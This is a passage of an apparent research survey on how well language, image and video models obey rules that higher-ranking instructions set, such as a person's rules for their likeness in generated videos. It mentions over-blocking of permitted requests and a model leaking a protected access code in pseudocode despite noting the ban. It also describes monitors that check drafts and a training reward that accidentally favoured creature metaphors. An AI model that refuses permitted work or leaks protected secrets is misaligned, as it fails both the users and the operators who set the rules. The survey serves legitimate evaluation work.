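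McCauley and colleagues also ran scenarios where the rule was in force but allowed the request. The models passed 96.6 percent of these on average, which suggests they rarely block requests that the rule allows. But these requests are easier than borderline ones, and most of the disagreements about Ana's comedy rule would be over borderline cases.

### How far results on text carry over to a video

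Every test so far has used text output. IHEval and *Control Illusion* used only rules that a short program can check, such as how many sentences to write. McCauley and colleagues used an AI judge in 1,103 of their scenarios, so their tests also cover topics and attitudes. The judge's verdicts matched those of people on all 300 responses in a validation sample.

Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026) found in *Seeing Through Conflicts* that training a model on conflicts between written instructions carried over only partly to cases where the user's instructions were inside an image.

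The results apply most directly to products where a language model rewrites the request first, because that model receives labelled messages. The model that draws Ana may receive no labels, so a high score on these tests is closer to a best case for a complete video service than to a prediction of how it will behave.

### Reasoning about priority before answering

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Zheng and colleagues tested whether this helps when system and user instructions conflict. They added a reminder to the system message, telling the model to think about how the two sets of instructions relate and to put the system's first. They also built VerIH, a set of 7,192 training examples, half of them with conflicts. In one, the system message requires at least eight highlighted passages, but the user asks for a meal plan without any special formatting.

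These are the percentages of IHEval's conflicts that three of their models handled correctly:

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning and reminder | Both, after VerIH training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1 | 34.8 | 46.5 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.1 | 40.7 | 47.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 42.9 | 71.1 | 91.0 | 92.5 |

For the two older models, the training added 17 to 18 points. The newest model gained 48 points from reasoning and the reminder alone, which left little room for the training to improve its score. It scored 91 percent, far above GPT-4o's 70 percent on the same benchmark, so IHEval's poor results from early 2025 are partly out of date. Scores on examples without a conflict stayed level or rose slightly after the training, so the models had not simply become less likely to follow instructions in general.

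An operator could adopt the reminder today, since it is only a few sentences long. Reasoning takes time and computing power on every request, including the many that conflict with nobody's rules. But making a video already takes a lot of both, so a short deliberation would hardly be noticeable.

### Several people in one video

Ben's rooftop video will probably include other colleagues, each with their own rules. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026; not the IHEval team) studied conflicts among many sources. They mention group chats with administrators, moderators and ordinary members as a case where four ranks are too few. They label every instruction with a number for its privilege and tell the model at the start that a lower number beats a higher one.

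The benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, has 853 tasks. In the 427 coding tasks, the model solves a small programming problem while following 12 style instructions with up to 12 levels of privilege. If one instruction demands tabs for indentation and another demands two spaces, the model should follow the one with the higher privilege. On average, a coding task contains 9.8 conflicts, and six instructions remain in force once these are resolved. The other 426 tasks come from realistic assignments for AI agents and have up to seven privilege levels, with an average of 12.8 instructions in force.

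The best of ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 percent of the tasks, and GPT 5.4 passed 39.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues contrast these scores with the more than 99 percent that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 on some tests with two levels.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a model can follow individual instructions quite well and still score poorly. A task counts as passed only if the response satisfies every instruction in force and, in the coding half, the program also works. A model that followed each of six style instructions 94 percent of the time, independently, would follow all six in 69 percent of tasks, which is close to GPT 5.4's score of 68 percent.

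The conflicts themselves also made the tasks harder, so the scoring doesn't explain everything. Zhang and colleagues made versions of the coding tasks with fewer levels and fewer conflicts but the same number of instructions in force. Accuracy was 7 to 24 points lower, depending on the model, in the version with 12 levels than in the one with six levels and no conflicts.

The models were also sensitive to how the ranks were written. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a scale on which the larger number wins, GPT 5.4 lost 8.4 points on the coding tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.0, although the order of the instructions was unchanged. Some other models improved. Shifting the numbers by up to three, which also kept the order the same, changed the verdict on at least 8 percent of tasks for five of the six models tested. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs, but an operator who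 designs a ranking would be wise to test its notation too.

Suppose two colleagues join Ana on the rooftop. Tom's rule is "always show me with a beer", and Marta, who is standing for the council, has written "only use me in videos about the election". Tom's rule is compatible with Ana's, because he can hold a beer while she holds nothing. Marta's rule conflicts with Ana's ban on political commentary only if the ban covers the whole video, rather than just what Ana says and does. The model has to determine what the ban covers before any ranking is useful.

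When rules conflict in ManyIH-Bench, one always wins, but neither Ana nor Marta outranks the other. The benchmark's instructions break ties in favour of the later text, which in a video app might mean the rule of whomever Ben picked last from the menu. It would be fairer to rank rules by type, with prohibitions above requirements. Then nobody would appear in a way they had forbidden, and Tom would at worst appear without his beer. Marta's rule effectively prohibits everything except the election, so in her case the service should probably tell Ben to make two videos.

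The all-or-nothing score is about right for a group video because everyone in it expects their own rules to be followed, though it seems harsh for a benchmark. If five people each set four rules and a model followed each rule 98 percent of the time, with independent errors, about a third of the videos would break at least one rule.

### Three ways to break the same rule

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, looked in models' written reasoning for why they failed, which a score doesn't show. They took conflicts from IHEval, placed zero, four or eight unrelated exchanges between the two conflicting instructions, and used an AI judge to find the first step where each failed response went wrong. They tested 541 formatting conflicts and 1,860 safety conflicts, such as attempts to extract a secret, at each conversation length.

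A model can miss a relevant instruction. For example, when Ben asks for stand-up at a rooftop party, the model reasons about the mayor, the jokes and the skyline but doesn't mention Ana's rule about alcohol. On formatting rules, missing the instruction became the main problem for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the conversation grew longer. It also became increasingly important for Gemma 4 31B, which failed much less often overall.

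A model can also identify both instructions but resolve the conflict wrongly. Its reasoning might include both Ana's ban on alcohol and Ben's wish for a champagne toast, but put Ben's wish first because he is the user. This error accounted for most of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's failures on formatting rules when nothing separated the two instructions, and for most of its failures on safety rules.

A model can also make the correct decision and then fail to act on it. For example, it reasons that Ana should drink juice, but the description it sends to the video model has her "raising a flute to the crowd". This type of failure was the most common one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on safety rules. Kariyappa and Suh give an example in which the system message forbids revealing an access code and the user asks for the system instructions as pseudocode. The model mentions the ban in its reasoning but includes the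 access code in the pseudocode.

No single type of error was the most common across all models and rules, so the right fix depends on both. Repeating Ana's rule next to Ben's request should help a model that missed the rule, but would do little for one that read it and wrongly put Ben's request first. It is also somewhat uncertain which error a model made, because its written reasoning is not a complete record of how it reached its answer.

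A video service is probably more likely than the models in these tests to make the right decision but fail to carry it out. A language model that has chosen juice only has to write "juice", but a video service has to pass that choice to another model, which must then draw a glass that nobody would mistake for wine.

### Checks before and after generation

Kariyappa and Suh noticed that models often recognise a conflict between instructions when asked only about that, even when they fail to act on it. In one small test, Gemma 4 31B stopped obeying an English-only instruction altogether once eight exchanges separated it from a request for French. When the same model was asked only whether the request conflicted with an earlier instruction, or whether its own answer had broken one, it was right almost every time.

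Two monitors build on this observation, both using the same model as the main task. The input monitor reads the conversation while the model prepares its answer. If it finds a conflict, it discards the draft, adds a warning and restarts the answer. The output monitor checks the finished draft against the higher-ranking instructions and has the model rewrite it if necessary.

In long conversations, the output monitor reduced violations of formatting rules by 81 to 99 percent across Gemma 4 31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The input monitor helped somewhat less, and even a general reminder to follow the hierarchy cut violations sharply. Results on safety rules were more mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often quoted a protected phrase while refusing to reveal it, and the monitor often let this through.

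Both monitors slow the service down. On requests without a conflict, Gemma's median response time rose from 46.8 seconds to 54.8 with the input monitor and 69.4 with the output monitor. False alarm rates varied widely between models. On compatible requests about formatting, GPT-5.3's output monitor never raised a false alarm, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's did so 13.9 percent of the time. A false alarm doesn't always spoil the answer, but at that rate, a service that blocked a video whenever the monitor reported a conflict would refuse about one harmless request in seven.

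Monitors may also matter less as the main model improves. Guo and colleagues tried several safeguards of this kind, including an output monitor, on GPT-5 Mini before and after its training. Most helped the original model, but the trained model gained little from them, and some made it less capable and less reliable. The monitor still helped against people deliberately trying to break the rules.

If the video model adds champagne that Ben never mentioned, only the output monitor could catch it. In a video service, that monitor would have to spot a champagne flute in a few frames, which is a different task from comparing two sentences.

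## Experiments on prohibitions in text

In most tests of conflicting instructions, the user asked for something that a higher-ranking message forbade. Ben will seldom ask for something Ana has forbidden. He wants a funny video, and whether it breaks Ana's rules usually depends on what the model adds unprompted. Text experiments on such additions are most relevant to rules about speech, such as a word that Ana's likeness must never say, because a language model may well write the script.

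An instruction to leave something out is called a negative constraint. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) studied prompts that programmers had written into their software and found that about 31 percent contained at least one negative constraint.

### How likely the word was before the ban

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested whether banning a word works less well when the model was likely to use that word anyway, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model that is small by current standards. Rana assembled 2,500 prompts that each call for one obvious word, such as "beans" for "Spill the ___" or "Paris" for the capital of France. To check that the word was obvious, Rana had a second model answer each prompt without seeing the intended word, and kept only the prompts where its answer matched that word.

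Each prompt came in two versions, identical except that one included a sentence forbidding the model to use a particular word. P₀ is the probability that the answer's first word is the forbidden one when the prompt lacks that sentence, and P₁ is the probability when the prompt includes it. Suppression is P₀ − P₁, so a ban that lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.2 has a suppression of 0.7.

Rana then generated 16 answers to each prompt with the ban in place, 40,000 in all, and counted how many contained the word.

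| P₀, before the ban | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 44% |

A simple curve fits these averages well:

probability of a violation = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P₀))

It rises from 5 percent when P₀ is 0 to 45 percent when P₀ is 1. It is much worse at predicting individual prompts, because a ban on a likely word tended to work either almost completely or hardly at all. In the top band, average suppression was 0.90 for prompts where the model's preferred answer obeyed the ban and 0.19 where it didn't. (Part of that gap follows from the definition, since a failure requires the word to stay likely.)

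The ban contributed little to the high success rate in the bottom band. Suppression averaged 0.02 in the 942 prompts that succeeded and −0.41 in the 62 that failed, so the ban made the word much more likely in the failures. These effects nearly cancel out across the band, so the word's average probability was about the same with the ban as without it.

These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. Rana found several errors in the first version and reran every experiment.

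### "Beach" and "sheet"

Suppose Ana is tired of jokes about how she pronounces her vowels, so she adds two rules: never let me say "beach", and never let me say "sheet". Ben asks for a video of her describing her summer holiday by the sea. Without any rules, "beach" might appear in 95 of 100 scripts, and "sheet" in only one, where she complains about the hotel.

If telling the model to avoid a word removes half of its appearances, as roughly happened with the most likely words in Rana's experiment, "beach" still appears in about 48 scripts out of 100 and "sheet" in one out of 200. The instruction works equally well for both words, yet the model's compliance rate is about 52 percent for the first rule and 99.5 percent for the second. The model would have scored 99 percent on the second rule even if the rule had no effect.

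Most real bans are probably closer to the first rule, because people who ban a word usually do so after hearing it too often.

### Whether naming the word makes it more likely

Ana's rule puts the word "sheet" into a prompt that otherwise wouldn't contain it. In people, trying not to think of a white bear can bring the bear to mind, and some researchers have looked for the same effect in language models. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports that models became more likely to produce a word after an instruction not to mention it, especially when meaningful distracting text followed. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found a milder effect, with a forbidden concept leaving much stronger traces in a model's internal activity than an unmentioned one, but generally weaker traces than one mentioned without being forbidden.

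Rana's results suggest that this priming occurs but explains only a minority of failures. The ban raised the word's probability in 27 percent of the prompts that failed, compared with 13 percent of those that succeeded. In another 40 percent of failures, the ban clearly lowered the probability, but not by enough. In the rest, the probability barely changed.

Rana also tested this on 250 prompts by copying the model's internal state from the run without the ban into the run with the ban, one layer at a time. In the last few of the 28 layers, the copying made the forbidden word more likely where the ban had worked and less likely where it had failed. In the failed cases, then, the ban itself had been pushing the model toward the word.

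Priming was the typical failure for words with a low P₀. Ana's rule about "beach" will therefore mostly fail because the word fits the scene too well, while her rule about "sheet" might occasionally cause the model to use that word.

Rana suggests leaving the word out of the instruction, for example by forbidding all cities instead of "Paris", but did not test this. A broader rule would also exclude more than intended. A rule against mentioning the seaside might keep "beach" out of the script, but it would also prevent Ben from making his holiday video.

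### Taking the word away

An operator can avoid the problem by enforcing the rule in software without showing it to the model. Before generating each token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine the probabilities. The software can set the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero.

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani et al., 2026) compared this with stating the rule in the prompt, using the party game Taboo. In Taboo, a player describes a target word so that others can guess it, without using the forbidden words printed on the card. The researchers copied out 194 Italian cards and had two open models write descriptions of up to 30 words. The stated rule covered the forbidden words and any others with the same root.

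They blocked words in two ways. One method banned every token that might belong to a forbidden word before the model started. The other let the model write freely, checked each finished word, and went back to replace it if it was forbidden. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that complied:

| Model | No rule | Rule in prompt | Blocked in advance | Blocked on appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
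| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0 | 91.2 | 98.5 | 96.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | 34.0 | 97.4 | 92.3 | 87.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 24.7 | 72.2 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

The baseline in the first column shows that these words were hard to avoid. The prompted rule eliminated 87 percent of Gemma's failures and 96 percent of those of gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, far more than the roughly half in Rana's top band. One likely reason is that a description leaves more room to work around a word than a one-word answer, which leaves none. A video script also leaves room, so Rana's 44 percent is probably too pessimistic for "beach".

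Reasoning made a large difference, and people showed a similar pattern. Under the strict rule about roots, human players who described cards aloud without preparation complied 82.1 percent of the time, while those who took time to write complied 97.5 percent. Each group produced only about 40 descriptions.

Nearly all the failures that remained with blocking were descriptions that used the target word itself, which the rules of Taboo forbid but which was not on the list of blocked words. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used the target in 12.9 percent of descriptions with no rule, 3.1 percent with the prompted rule and 17.5 percent with blocking. Perhaps the written rule made it clear that this was a guessing game, whereas blocking only removed the words the model would otherwise have used and left the target as the next most likely choice.

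Blocking guarantees that the listed words stay out of the script, but it doesn't control what replaces them. If the software blocks "beach", the script may use "shore", which is fine because Ana only minds the pronunciation. But if she wants no talk of drinking, blocking "champagne" isn't enough, because the script may use "prosecco" instead.

Blocking in advance can also remove too much. One card listed the Italian phrase "per la miseria", so the software banned all 2,171 tokens that looked like a form of "per" or "la", two of the most common Italian words. Checking finished words avoids most of this. To follow Ana's rule, the software would also need to identify who is speaking, since the rule doesn't stop the hotel receptionist from saying "sheet".

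Blocking words didn't seem to make descriptions less useful overall. People guessed the target from 38 percent of the descriptions written with blocked words and 23 percent of those written with a rule in the prompt. Some descriptions written under blocking were fluent but nonsensical, such as one that described semolina as a small, often salty drop of liquid.

### Forbidden words on current models

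Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B are much weaker than the models a large video service would use. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, on short texts with between one and 12 rules. A program checked every rule. When the only rule was to avoid a particular word, the models complied 98 percent of the time on average. With eight or more rules, they still avoided the word 87.4 percent of the time. Compliance with most other kinds of rule, such as an exact number of sentences, fell far more. A rooftop video with Ana, Tom and Marta in it could easily involve eight rules.

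Every prompt in this benchmark contained at least one rule, so there is no baseline for how often the forbidden words would have appeared without one. The 98 percent result could be impressive if most of those words were likely to appear, or trivial if most were unlikely to.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a current model with an unusually high baseline for certain words. The company had trained its models to adopt a "nerdy" personality on request, and the scoring accidentally favored metaphors about creatures. After GPT-5.1 came out, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. This usage spread to conversations without the nerdy personality and persisted in GPT-5.5, whose training began before OpenAI found the cause.

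OpenAI's stopgap was a prohibition in the instructions for Codex, its coding assistant. Willison (2026) quotes the text, which bans goblins, pigeons, four other named creatures and animals in general unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. OpenAI didn't publish how often GPT-5.5 obeyed. But the episode shows that a baseline depends on the model as well as the scene, so one of Ana's rules could start failing after a model update unrelated to her.

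For later models, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, which lowers the baseline, but an operator can hardly do that for every word that any user dislikes.

Large models probably also break a ban more often when the banned word is more likely to appear without it, since a more likely word gives any imperfect ban more chances to fail. The rates don't carry over, so a 7-billion-parameter model's 44 percent violation rate on its hardest bans doesn't predict how often GPT-5.5 would say "beach." An operator can measure the baseline on its own model by generating scripts without the rule and counting how many contain the word.

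### Topics, which a program can't look up

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) argues that companies should enforce well-defined rules with mechanisms that always behave the same way, rather than with a language model. A ban on a word suits this approach, because a program can search the script for "beach" and the service can write another script if the word appears. Blocking the word is more reliable than retrying, which has a limited effect because the same prompts tend to fail again. When Vasileva gave three models five attempts at a set of rules, the success rate rose by at most 22 to 24 points, whereas independent attempts would have added more than 50.

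None of this works for "no political commentary". A list of political words would have to include "party", which would block much of what Ana might say about the party on Ben's rooftop. The list would also miss "so somebody finally paid for the potholes", which is plainly political on the night the mayor loses. Even clear cases like these need a judge that understands the sentence, and people disagree about borderline ones. Vasileva excluded all such rules so that a program could check the output.

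*DUET* (Li, Li and Que, 2026) tested whether small models obey prohibitions, using a benchmark built at the Chinese company Tencent. Each test puts one in the system prompt and adds a request likely to draw out the forbidden content, either openly or in innocent-looking words. One category covers a business's own restrictions, such as rules about competitors and off-limits topics. Four Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters complied with these restrictions 20 to 26 percent of the time, according to an AI judge, and with safety rules 83 to 96 percent of the time.

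Safety training had presumably already taught the models to refuse most of the unsafe requests, so the written rule could add few refusals. Ana's rules are more like the business restrictions.

Li and colleagues improved compliance with a training method that resembles Rana's comparison of P₀ and P₁. They ran two copies of one model, gave the prohibition to only one, and found the tokens where the predictions differed most. They then trained a model to match the copy with the prohibition at those tokens. This raised compliance with business restrictions to between 53 and 60 percent. Another method, which took less compute, was to start the model's answer with a reminder that it must comply. For Qwen3-8B, this raised compliance from 25 to 49 percent but caused severe over-blocking, with the share of permitted requests that it answered properly falling from 86 to 46 percent.

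Current large models do far better on rules about content. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, wrote policies for 30 imaginary companies and tested nine models released in 2025 and 2026. When a request involved just one policy, the five models they checked made errors 2.4 to 4.2 percent of the time. That fits the high compliance with topic rules that McCauley and colleagues found. It also means that the 20 to 26 percent from small models can't be used to estimate how a leading model would perform.

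The same models often made mistakes when several policies applied at once. In one example, a customer with diabetes asks a company's chatbot about lunch. The chatbot may describe the company's products but may not give personal medical advice, so it should describe the food and leave out the advice. Across all nine models, 33.1 percent of answers to requests involving several policies either included something forbidden or omitted something required. For requests that were partly allowed and partly forbidden, the error rate was 13.2 percent for GPT-5.5 and 14.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An AI judge graded each answer against a list of required and forbidden content for that request.

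Ben's request for a stand-up routine set on election night is of this type. A good script has jokes about Ana's first year abroad, perhaps with cheering in the background, and no remark about who lost. A model can fail by having Ana comment on the mayor or by leaving out election night.

Liu and colleagues also put 90 combined requests to three real city chatbots, which got 44 of them wrong. The researchers designed these requests to be difficult, so ordinary residents probably get wrong answers less often. But in a separate sample of 1,000 cases from deployed chatbots, nearly half involved more than one policy, and those cases were about three times as likely to go wrong as the others.

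## Experiments on prohibitions in images and video

Even if the language model that prepares Ben's video correctly ends its description for the video model with "no alcohol", the video model still has to leave the alcohol out. Leading language models usually obey a single ban like this, but image and video models do so much less reliably, partly because of how they process text.

### Why "no alcohol" can put alcohol in the picture

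A text encoder turns each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents the word in its context. Many image models use an encoder called CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. Captions mostly describe what a picture contains, so CLIP had little chance to learn what "no" means, and its embedding of "no alcohol" mostly represents alcohol. *SpaceVLM* (2025) describes the usual result, in which the image contains objects that the prompt explicitly excluded.

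*Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* (Li, van de Weijer and colleagues, 2024) studied this in Stable Diffusion, an open image model, using a prompt that is almost the reverse of one of Ana's rules. Across 1,000 images of "a man without glasses", an automatic detector gave glasses a score of 0.819. For "a face without glasses", the score was 0.122. Both prompts contain "without glasses", so the encoder's trouble with "without" can't fully explain the high score for the first. Part of the explanation is that many training photographs of men show glasses that the labels don't mention. The model therefore learned glasses as part of what a man looks like, and often drew them when the prompt was just "a man".

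Rana similarly found that bans on words failed most often when the model was likely to use those words anyway. *Negation without Confusion* (Park, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for images. Image models can easily draw a room without bread, but they tend to include bread when asked for "a bakery without bread". They probably associate champagne with rooftop parties in the same way that they associate bread with bakeries.

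Removing the word's embedding isn't enough to fix this. Stable Diffusion's encoder always produces 77 embeddings and fills the places after the prompt with end-of-text markers. It also copies information about the whole prompt into these markers. When Li, van de Weijer and colleagues set only the embedding of "glasses" or only the markers to zero, the man kept his glasses. Setting both to zero removed the glasses but often changed other parts of the picture too.

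Park and colleagues instead try to separate the bread from the bakery in the prompt's embedding. A language model writes one set of prompts full of bread and another describing a bakery without any. Software finds the main direction of each set's embeddings, removes the bread direction from the original prompt's embedding, and restores some of the style lost in the process. On a score where 1 is best, the method raised the image model FLUX.1 from 0.661 to 0.842 and the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.460 to 0.595. Without the method, FLUX.1 scored 0.250 on prompts with "without" and 0.762 on prompts with "no". Some of that gap may come from the objects in those prompts rather than the wording, but an operator could easily test both wordings.

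Image models also strongly associate some faces with particular features. In *Translation of Text Embedding via Delta Vector to Suppress Strongly Entangled Content*, Koh, Hong and colleagues (2025) found that Stable Diffusion almost always gave Charlie Chaplin a moustache, even when instructed not to. Unwanted features were even harder to suppress in models further trained on a few photographs of one subject. If a dog wears glasses in those photographs, the model learns the glasses as part of the dog.

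This is good news for Ana's glasses rule. If she wears glasses in her stored likeness, the model may well draw them without any instruction. Somebody who has since had laser surgery and writes "never show me with glasses" has a much harder rule, though it is about the same object. (A service might store likenesses in some other way, so the effect could be weaker there.)

### What a negative prompt changes

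Some image tools have a second text field, the negative prompt, for things the picture should not contain. Listing something there works differently from writing "no" in the main prompt.

At each step of removing noise, a diffusion model predicts which part of the current picture is noise. With a technique called classifier-free guidance, it does this twice, once with the prompt and once with no text, and then exaggerates the difference:

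ε̂ = ε(∅) + γ · (ε(p) − ε(∅))

Here ε(p) is the prediction with prompt p, ε(∅) is the prediction with empty text, and γ is the guidance scale. If γ is 1, the result is ε(p). Larger values push the picture further toward the prompt. If the prompt ends in "no alcohol", those words are part of p, so the formula pushes the picture toward the encoder's representation of them, which may mostly represent alcohol.

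A negative prompt n replaces the empty text:

ε̂ = ε(n) + γ · (ε(p) − ε(n))

With γ = 7, this comes to 7·ε(p) − 6·ε(n). The operator writes only "alcohol" in the field, so the encoder doesn't have to process a "no". *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) explains that the subtraction removes the alcohol.

*Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) points out that replacing the neutral prediction with n also makes n appear twice in the formula, as the starting point and as the thing to move away from. According to *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025), which summarises earlier work on images, a negative prompt works if the software applies it in the middle steps and does very little in the last ones. Applying it only in the first steps can add the unwanted object to a picture that would not otherwise have had it.

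An operator also couldn't just paste Ana's rules into the negative prompt. "Never show me holding alcohol" would steer the picture away from people holding things, so something has to reduce the sentence to "alcohol" first. The negative prompt would then apply to the whole picture, including Tom, whose own rule is to be shown with a beer. The glasses rule belongs in the main prompt because it requires something to appear.

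### A cup that is not red

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, October 2026) compared requests and prohibitions in image prompts of equal complexity. Its 4,800 prompts describe everyday objects, such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". Each prompt contains up to two positive statements and up to two negated ones, about colour, material, relative size, direction, distance or depth. Eleven open-weight model configurations each made four images per prompt, or 211,200 in total.

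Every object named in the prompt has to appear in the picture. Otherwise, a model could satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by drawing no bench, much as a service could satisfy Ana's prohibitions by refusing to make the video. Detection software checks each object and statement separately, and its results matched human annotators' judgments fairly well.

Nine of the eleven configurations did worse on one negated statement than on one positive statement. The exceptions were two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which did badly overall. The table gives the percentage of correct images for some of the models.

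| Model | One positive statement | One negated statement | Two of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3 | 42.6 | 6.4 |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8 | 29.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5 | 35.2 | 5.2 |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2 | 48.7 | 6.2 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2 | 54.8 | 4.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1 | 44.1 | 0.5 |

FLUX.2-dev was the best at drawing what people ask for, but Janus-Pro-7B was the best at following a single prohibition. The results in the last column are discouraging for group videos, but much of that drop is not due to negation, since the best model got only 50.1 percent of images right even with two positive statements and no negated ones.

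Colour had by far the largest gap, with accuracy falling from 85.0 percent on positive statements to 31.3 percent on negated ones. This is surprising because there are many other colours, so a model that ignored the words "non-red" would presumably still get most cups right. The low score suggests that mentioning red often made the cup red. Elfatairy and colleagues can't confirm this, because they had no control prompt that simply asked for a cup. They also tested only one wording, and "non-red" is slightly odd English.

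Accuracy on distance barely changed with negation, from 45.8 to 43.2 percent. The models were already bad at placing objects near or far apart on request, so they had less accuracy to lose, and the small drop doesn't mean that they understood "not near". For depth, negated statements scored slightly higher, mainly because the scoring software passes them when it can't determine which object is in front.

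The most common reason a statement failed was that the picture showed what the prompt forbade, which accounted for 41.5 percent of the 280,067 failures. Half of the 475,200 statements were negated, so roughly 49 percent of negated statements ended in a violation, as calculated from the published counts.

A better text encoder may not be enough to make image generators follow negation. Replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder with one trained on negation raised its overall accuracy from 14.5 to 14.9 percent, though the two versions also used different guidance scales. *SpaceVLM* reports a much larger improvement, up to 37 percent, after removing the negated concept from the embedding in another generator, but the test had only 107 prompts. The generator must also be able to use the encoder's distinction between wanted and unwanted concepts, and one trained on ordinary captions may never have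 learned to do so.

No prompt in *NegT2IBench* includes people, bans a whole object or forbids an interaction such as holding. The results therefore apply more closely to a rule like "never show me in a red dress" than to Ana's rule about alcohol.

### A desk without a lamp

In November 2026, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues published *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, which presents a benchmark that covers missing objects. They wrote 759,869 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt asks for something and the other excludes it. They made images for about 152,000 pairs with each of three open models, and for up to 1,200 pairs with each of three closed ones.

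Three programs that can recognise things in pictures estimate how confident they are that, say, the lamp is there, and the benchmark takes the median. R⁺ is this score when the prompt asks for the lamp, and R⁻ is the score when the prompt excludes it. The Negation Sensitivity Index is the difference:

NSI = R⁺ − R⁻

If the recognition programs were perfect, a model that always draws the lamp on request and always omits it when told to would score 1. Each item also gets a label, and the two most relevant are "always present", for items with both scores at least 0.7, and "weakly rendered", for most items with R⁺ below 0.7.

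| Model | NSI | Always present | Partly suppressed | Weakly rendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 (klein-9B) | 0.038 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 71.8% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.031 | 13.0% | 12.5% | 74.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.020 | 16.9% | 9.2% | 73.6% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.093 | 11.4% | 24.8% | 62.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 0.090 | 7.7% | 19.0% | 71.4% |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.027 | 19.3% | 13.2% | 67.5% |

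Gautam and colleagues tested the closed models on different prompts from the open ones, and tested Midjourney only on prompts with words such as "no" and "not". They therefore also ran the open models on the closed models' prompts. GPT-Image-1.5 still scored about 3.5 times the open models' average, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image 3.3 times, while Midjourney did no better than the open models.

There were almost no cases where a model drew a thing when the prompt excluded it but not when the prompt asked for it. This doesn't contradict the idea that naming alcohol can cause it to appear, because both prompts name the thing. Testing whether "no lamp" adds lamps would take a third prompt that doesn't mention lamps.

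### Why an index of 0.04 is not a 96 percent violation rate

R is a confidence score, not a share of images, so an NSI of 0.04 does not mean that the model obeys 4 percent of the time. The recognition programs are also poorly calibrated. CLIP, one of the three, mostly gave scores between 0.58 and 0.63 whatever the picture contained. A model that always draws the lamp when asked and always leaves it out when told to would have an NSI of 0.04 if the median scores were 0.64 and 0.60.

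The index can also be low because the model didn't draw the thing properly in either picture. A model that can't draw lamps scores near zero without breaking a rule against them. Many items were weakly rendered, and they lower the total because their average index on the open models was close to zero. Whether the model or the recognition programs were at fault can't be determined from the scores alone.

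Gautam and colleagues had nine annotators look at images from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 for 420 of the items. In the representative part of this sample, the annotators saw the excluded thing in 87.3 percent of the images whose prompts excluded it. They put 59.8 percent of the items in the "always present" group, far more than the programs did. They also found more clear successes than the programs did, 6.2 percent compared with 0.5 percent. So the violation rate of these two models was very high, but that conclusion comes from the human ratings and couldn't have come from the index. The annotators often disagreed, and they didn't rate any closed models.

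The 87.3 percent is probably still too pessimistic for Ana's case. Many of the prompts specify the state of something that has to be in the picture, such as an unopened pitcher plant, and that state may be harder to judge than whether somebody has a beer. The wording of the prohibition also mattered. The open models were most sensitive to opposites, such as "dirty" for "clean", and least sensitive to phrases like "no streetlights". Relations, such as something being "not on the table", were harder than other targets. Ana's rule has both difficulties, because "never" works like "no" and "holding" is a relation.

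### Prohibitions in video

A forbidden object has more chances to appear in a video than in an image. In *NEGATE*, Kang and Lin (2026) developed a method for enforcing prohibitions in video models without retraining them and tested it on Mochi, an open model.

Their software first finds the forbidden part of the prompt, for example "vehicles" in "a highway at sunset, with no vehicles". At each step, it calculates two directions:

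δ = γ · (ε(p) − ε(∅))
a = ε(n) − ε(∅)

The first is the ordinary push toward the prompt, and the second is the direction that leads toward vehicles. The product a·δ measures how far the push goes in the direction of vehicles, and the method requires it to stay at or below a limit b. If it is too large, the software makes the smallest correction that brings it down to the limit:

δ* = δ − λ·a, with λ = max(0, a·δ − b) / ‖a‖²

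The model then uses ε(∅) + δ* as its prediction. If the push was already within the limit, λ is zero and the push is unchanged. A negative prompt, by contrast, subtracts the same thing at every step, even when this isn't needed. The method also keeps the neutral starting point ε(∅). The limit is loose at first, so that the scene can take shape, and tightens to zero by the end.

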